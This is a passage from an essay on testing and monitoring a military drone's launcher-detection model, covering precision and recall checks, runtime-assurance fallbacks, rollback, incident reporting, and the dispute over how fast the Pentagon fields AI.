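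These signals can raise an alarm, but a person has to find the cause. An analyst could check 50 random launcher labels against the pictures each week, which would take less than an hour at a minute each. If the detector's precision is 75 per cent, 37 or 38 labels should be right. If only 25 are, the detector has almost certainly got worse.

Recall takes much more work to check. In the test, the detector missed 10 launchers, which were among the 880 vehicles it gave other labels. More than half the time, an analyst who looked at 50 of those vehicles would find none of the missed launchers. Looking at all 880 takes about 15 hours. It is easier to drive a known launcher, or a good replica, past the drone every week and record whether the detector finds it.

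Patrol reports are a poor measure of a launcher detector's errors because patrols tend to go where the map shows a threat. The reports correct many false alarms but few misses, since a missed launcher doesn't appear in the records until it fires. A log of these corrections can therefore make the detector seem to raise too many alarms while it is missing more launchers every month. If the team responds by raising the cut-off, the detector will miss even more.

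### Fallbacks, rollback and incident reports

Runtime assurance provides a replacement when a monitor detects that a model has become unreliable. It pairs a strong but unpredictable model with a simpler, more dependable one, and adds software that decides at each moment which to use. The U.S. Department of Defense's guidebook suggests making that decision by asking whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the answer.

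For the drone, the simpler fallback model might report only "large vehicle" and leave an analyst to identify it. The next table gives the share of launchers the team would catch if it snows one day in five. It assumes that the detector finds 90 per cent of launchers in normal weather and 40 per cent in snow, and that the fallback finds 60 per cent in both. A good monitor chooses the right model 95 per cent of the time. A poor one detects only half of the snow cases and switches to the fallback needlessly in a fifth of the normal ones.

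| Arrangement | Normal weather | Snow | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 90 per cent | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |
| With a good monitor | 88.5 per cent | 59 per cent | 82.6 per cent |
| With a poor monitor | 84 per cent | 50 per cent | 77.2 per cent |

A poor monitor is worse overall than none, so testers have to measure it separately. The guidebook also calls for checks that switching is quick and reliable in both directions, that the fallback does its job, and that the combined system has enough power and cooling. The terminals at Fort Irwin showed why power and cooling matter. If the fallback is a person, testers have to allow for fatigue, slow reactions and lost practice, since an analyst who hasn't watched drone video for three months won't spot 85 per cent of launchers on the first snowy morning.

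Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a bad update. Under the Pentagon's manual, fielded systems should have this ability, along with automatic alerts or disengagement. The team needs saved copies of the model, the converter and their settings, because an old detector may not work with a new converter. It should rehearse rollback with some drones out of contact, since those will keep running the bad version until they reconnect. The bad version's labels also stay on the map after rollback until somebody rechecks them.

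Incident reports record evidence that automatic monitoring misses. A useful report on a wrong symbol includes the picture, the output, the version numbers, what the planner did and what the vehicle turned out to be. Near misses should be reported too, such as a convoy that turned back in time or the Chinese ship that US forces almost boarded. Lugo and Davis, citing research at a space centre, warn that failures recur when lessons stay informal, and propose that programmes consider those lessons at set review points. The brigade also needs to name in advance an officer who can switch the detector off. Otherwise the detector may keep running even after staff file thorough reports on three false alarms from pipe lorries.

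### The dispute over speed

All this takes time and staff, and the Pentagon's leaders want AI in use sooner. The department's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 treats slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect systems. It counts testing, certification and authorisation among the obstacles to remove, and aims to give troops access to new commercial models within 30 days of public release. According to GAO, an acquisition strategy from November 2025 had already made speed of delivery its organising principle. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll made the same argument about NGC2 in July, saying the biggest risk to national defence was moving too slowly.

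The argument is strong, because waiting leaves soldiers with the old system, which also makes mistakes. The school in Minab, for example, was in a database whose replacement was years late. Some faults also appear only in use, as the problems with long passwords and overheated terminals did.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees testing across the services and wrote the 2024 manual, to shrink from 94 people to 46. The Pentagon called the functions it was cutting redundant. Its more recent budget request would cut the office by two-thirds, and its responsible-AI staff also has vacancies. The services' own testers, such as the Army's test command, still run the trials, but the cuts leave fewer people outside the services who can reject an inadequate plan or report a poor result to Congress.

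Automation could make up for part of this, but the September instruction calls for operational testers to observe development and use validated automated results, and both take skilled people. A 30-day target leaves time to rerun an existing test on a new model, but little time to design one for a new use.

I think the case for early fielding is strongest for faults that users can see. Users notice an overheated terminal within minutes, and the maker can fix it before the next exercise. But they may never discover that a detector has mislabelled a lorry, and a commander may take the lack of complaints as a reason to use the detector for targeting.

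That suggests fielding the drone pipeline early for routing, with conditions. Analysts would keep watching a random tenth of the video without seeing the detector's labels, so that the brigade learns what the detector misses. A tester from outside the programme would see those results every month and could require the brigade to suspend the detector. The pipeline would need a separate trial before being used for targeting, even if the routing planners are happy with the map.
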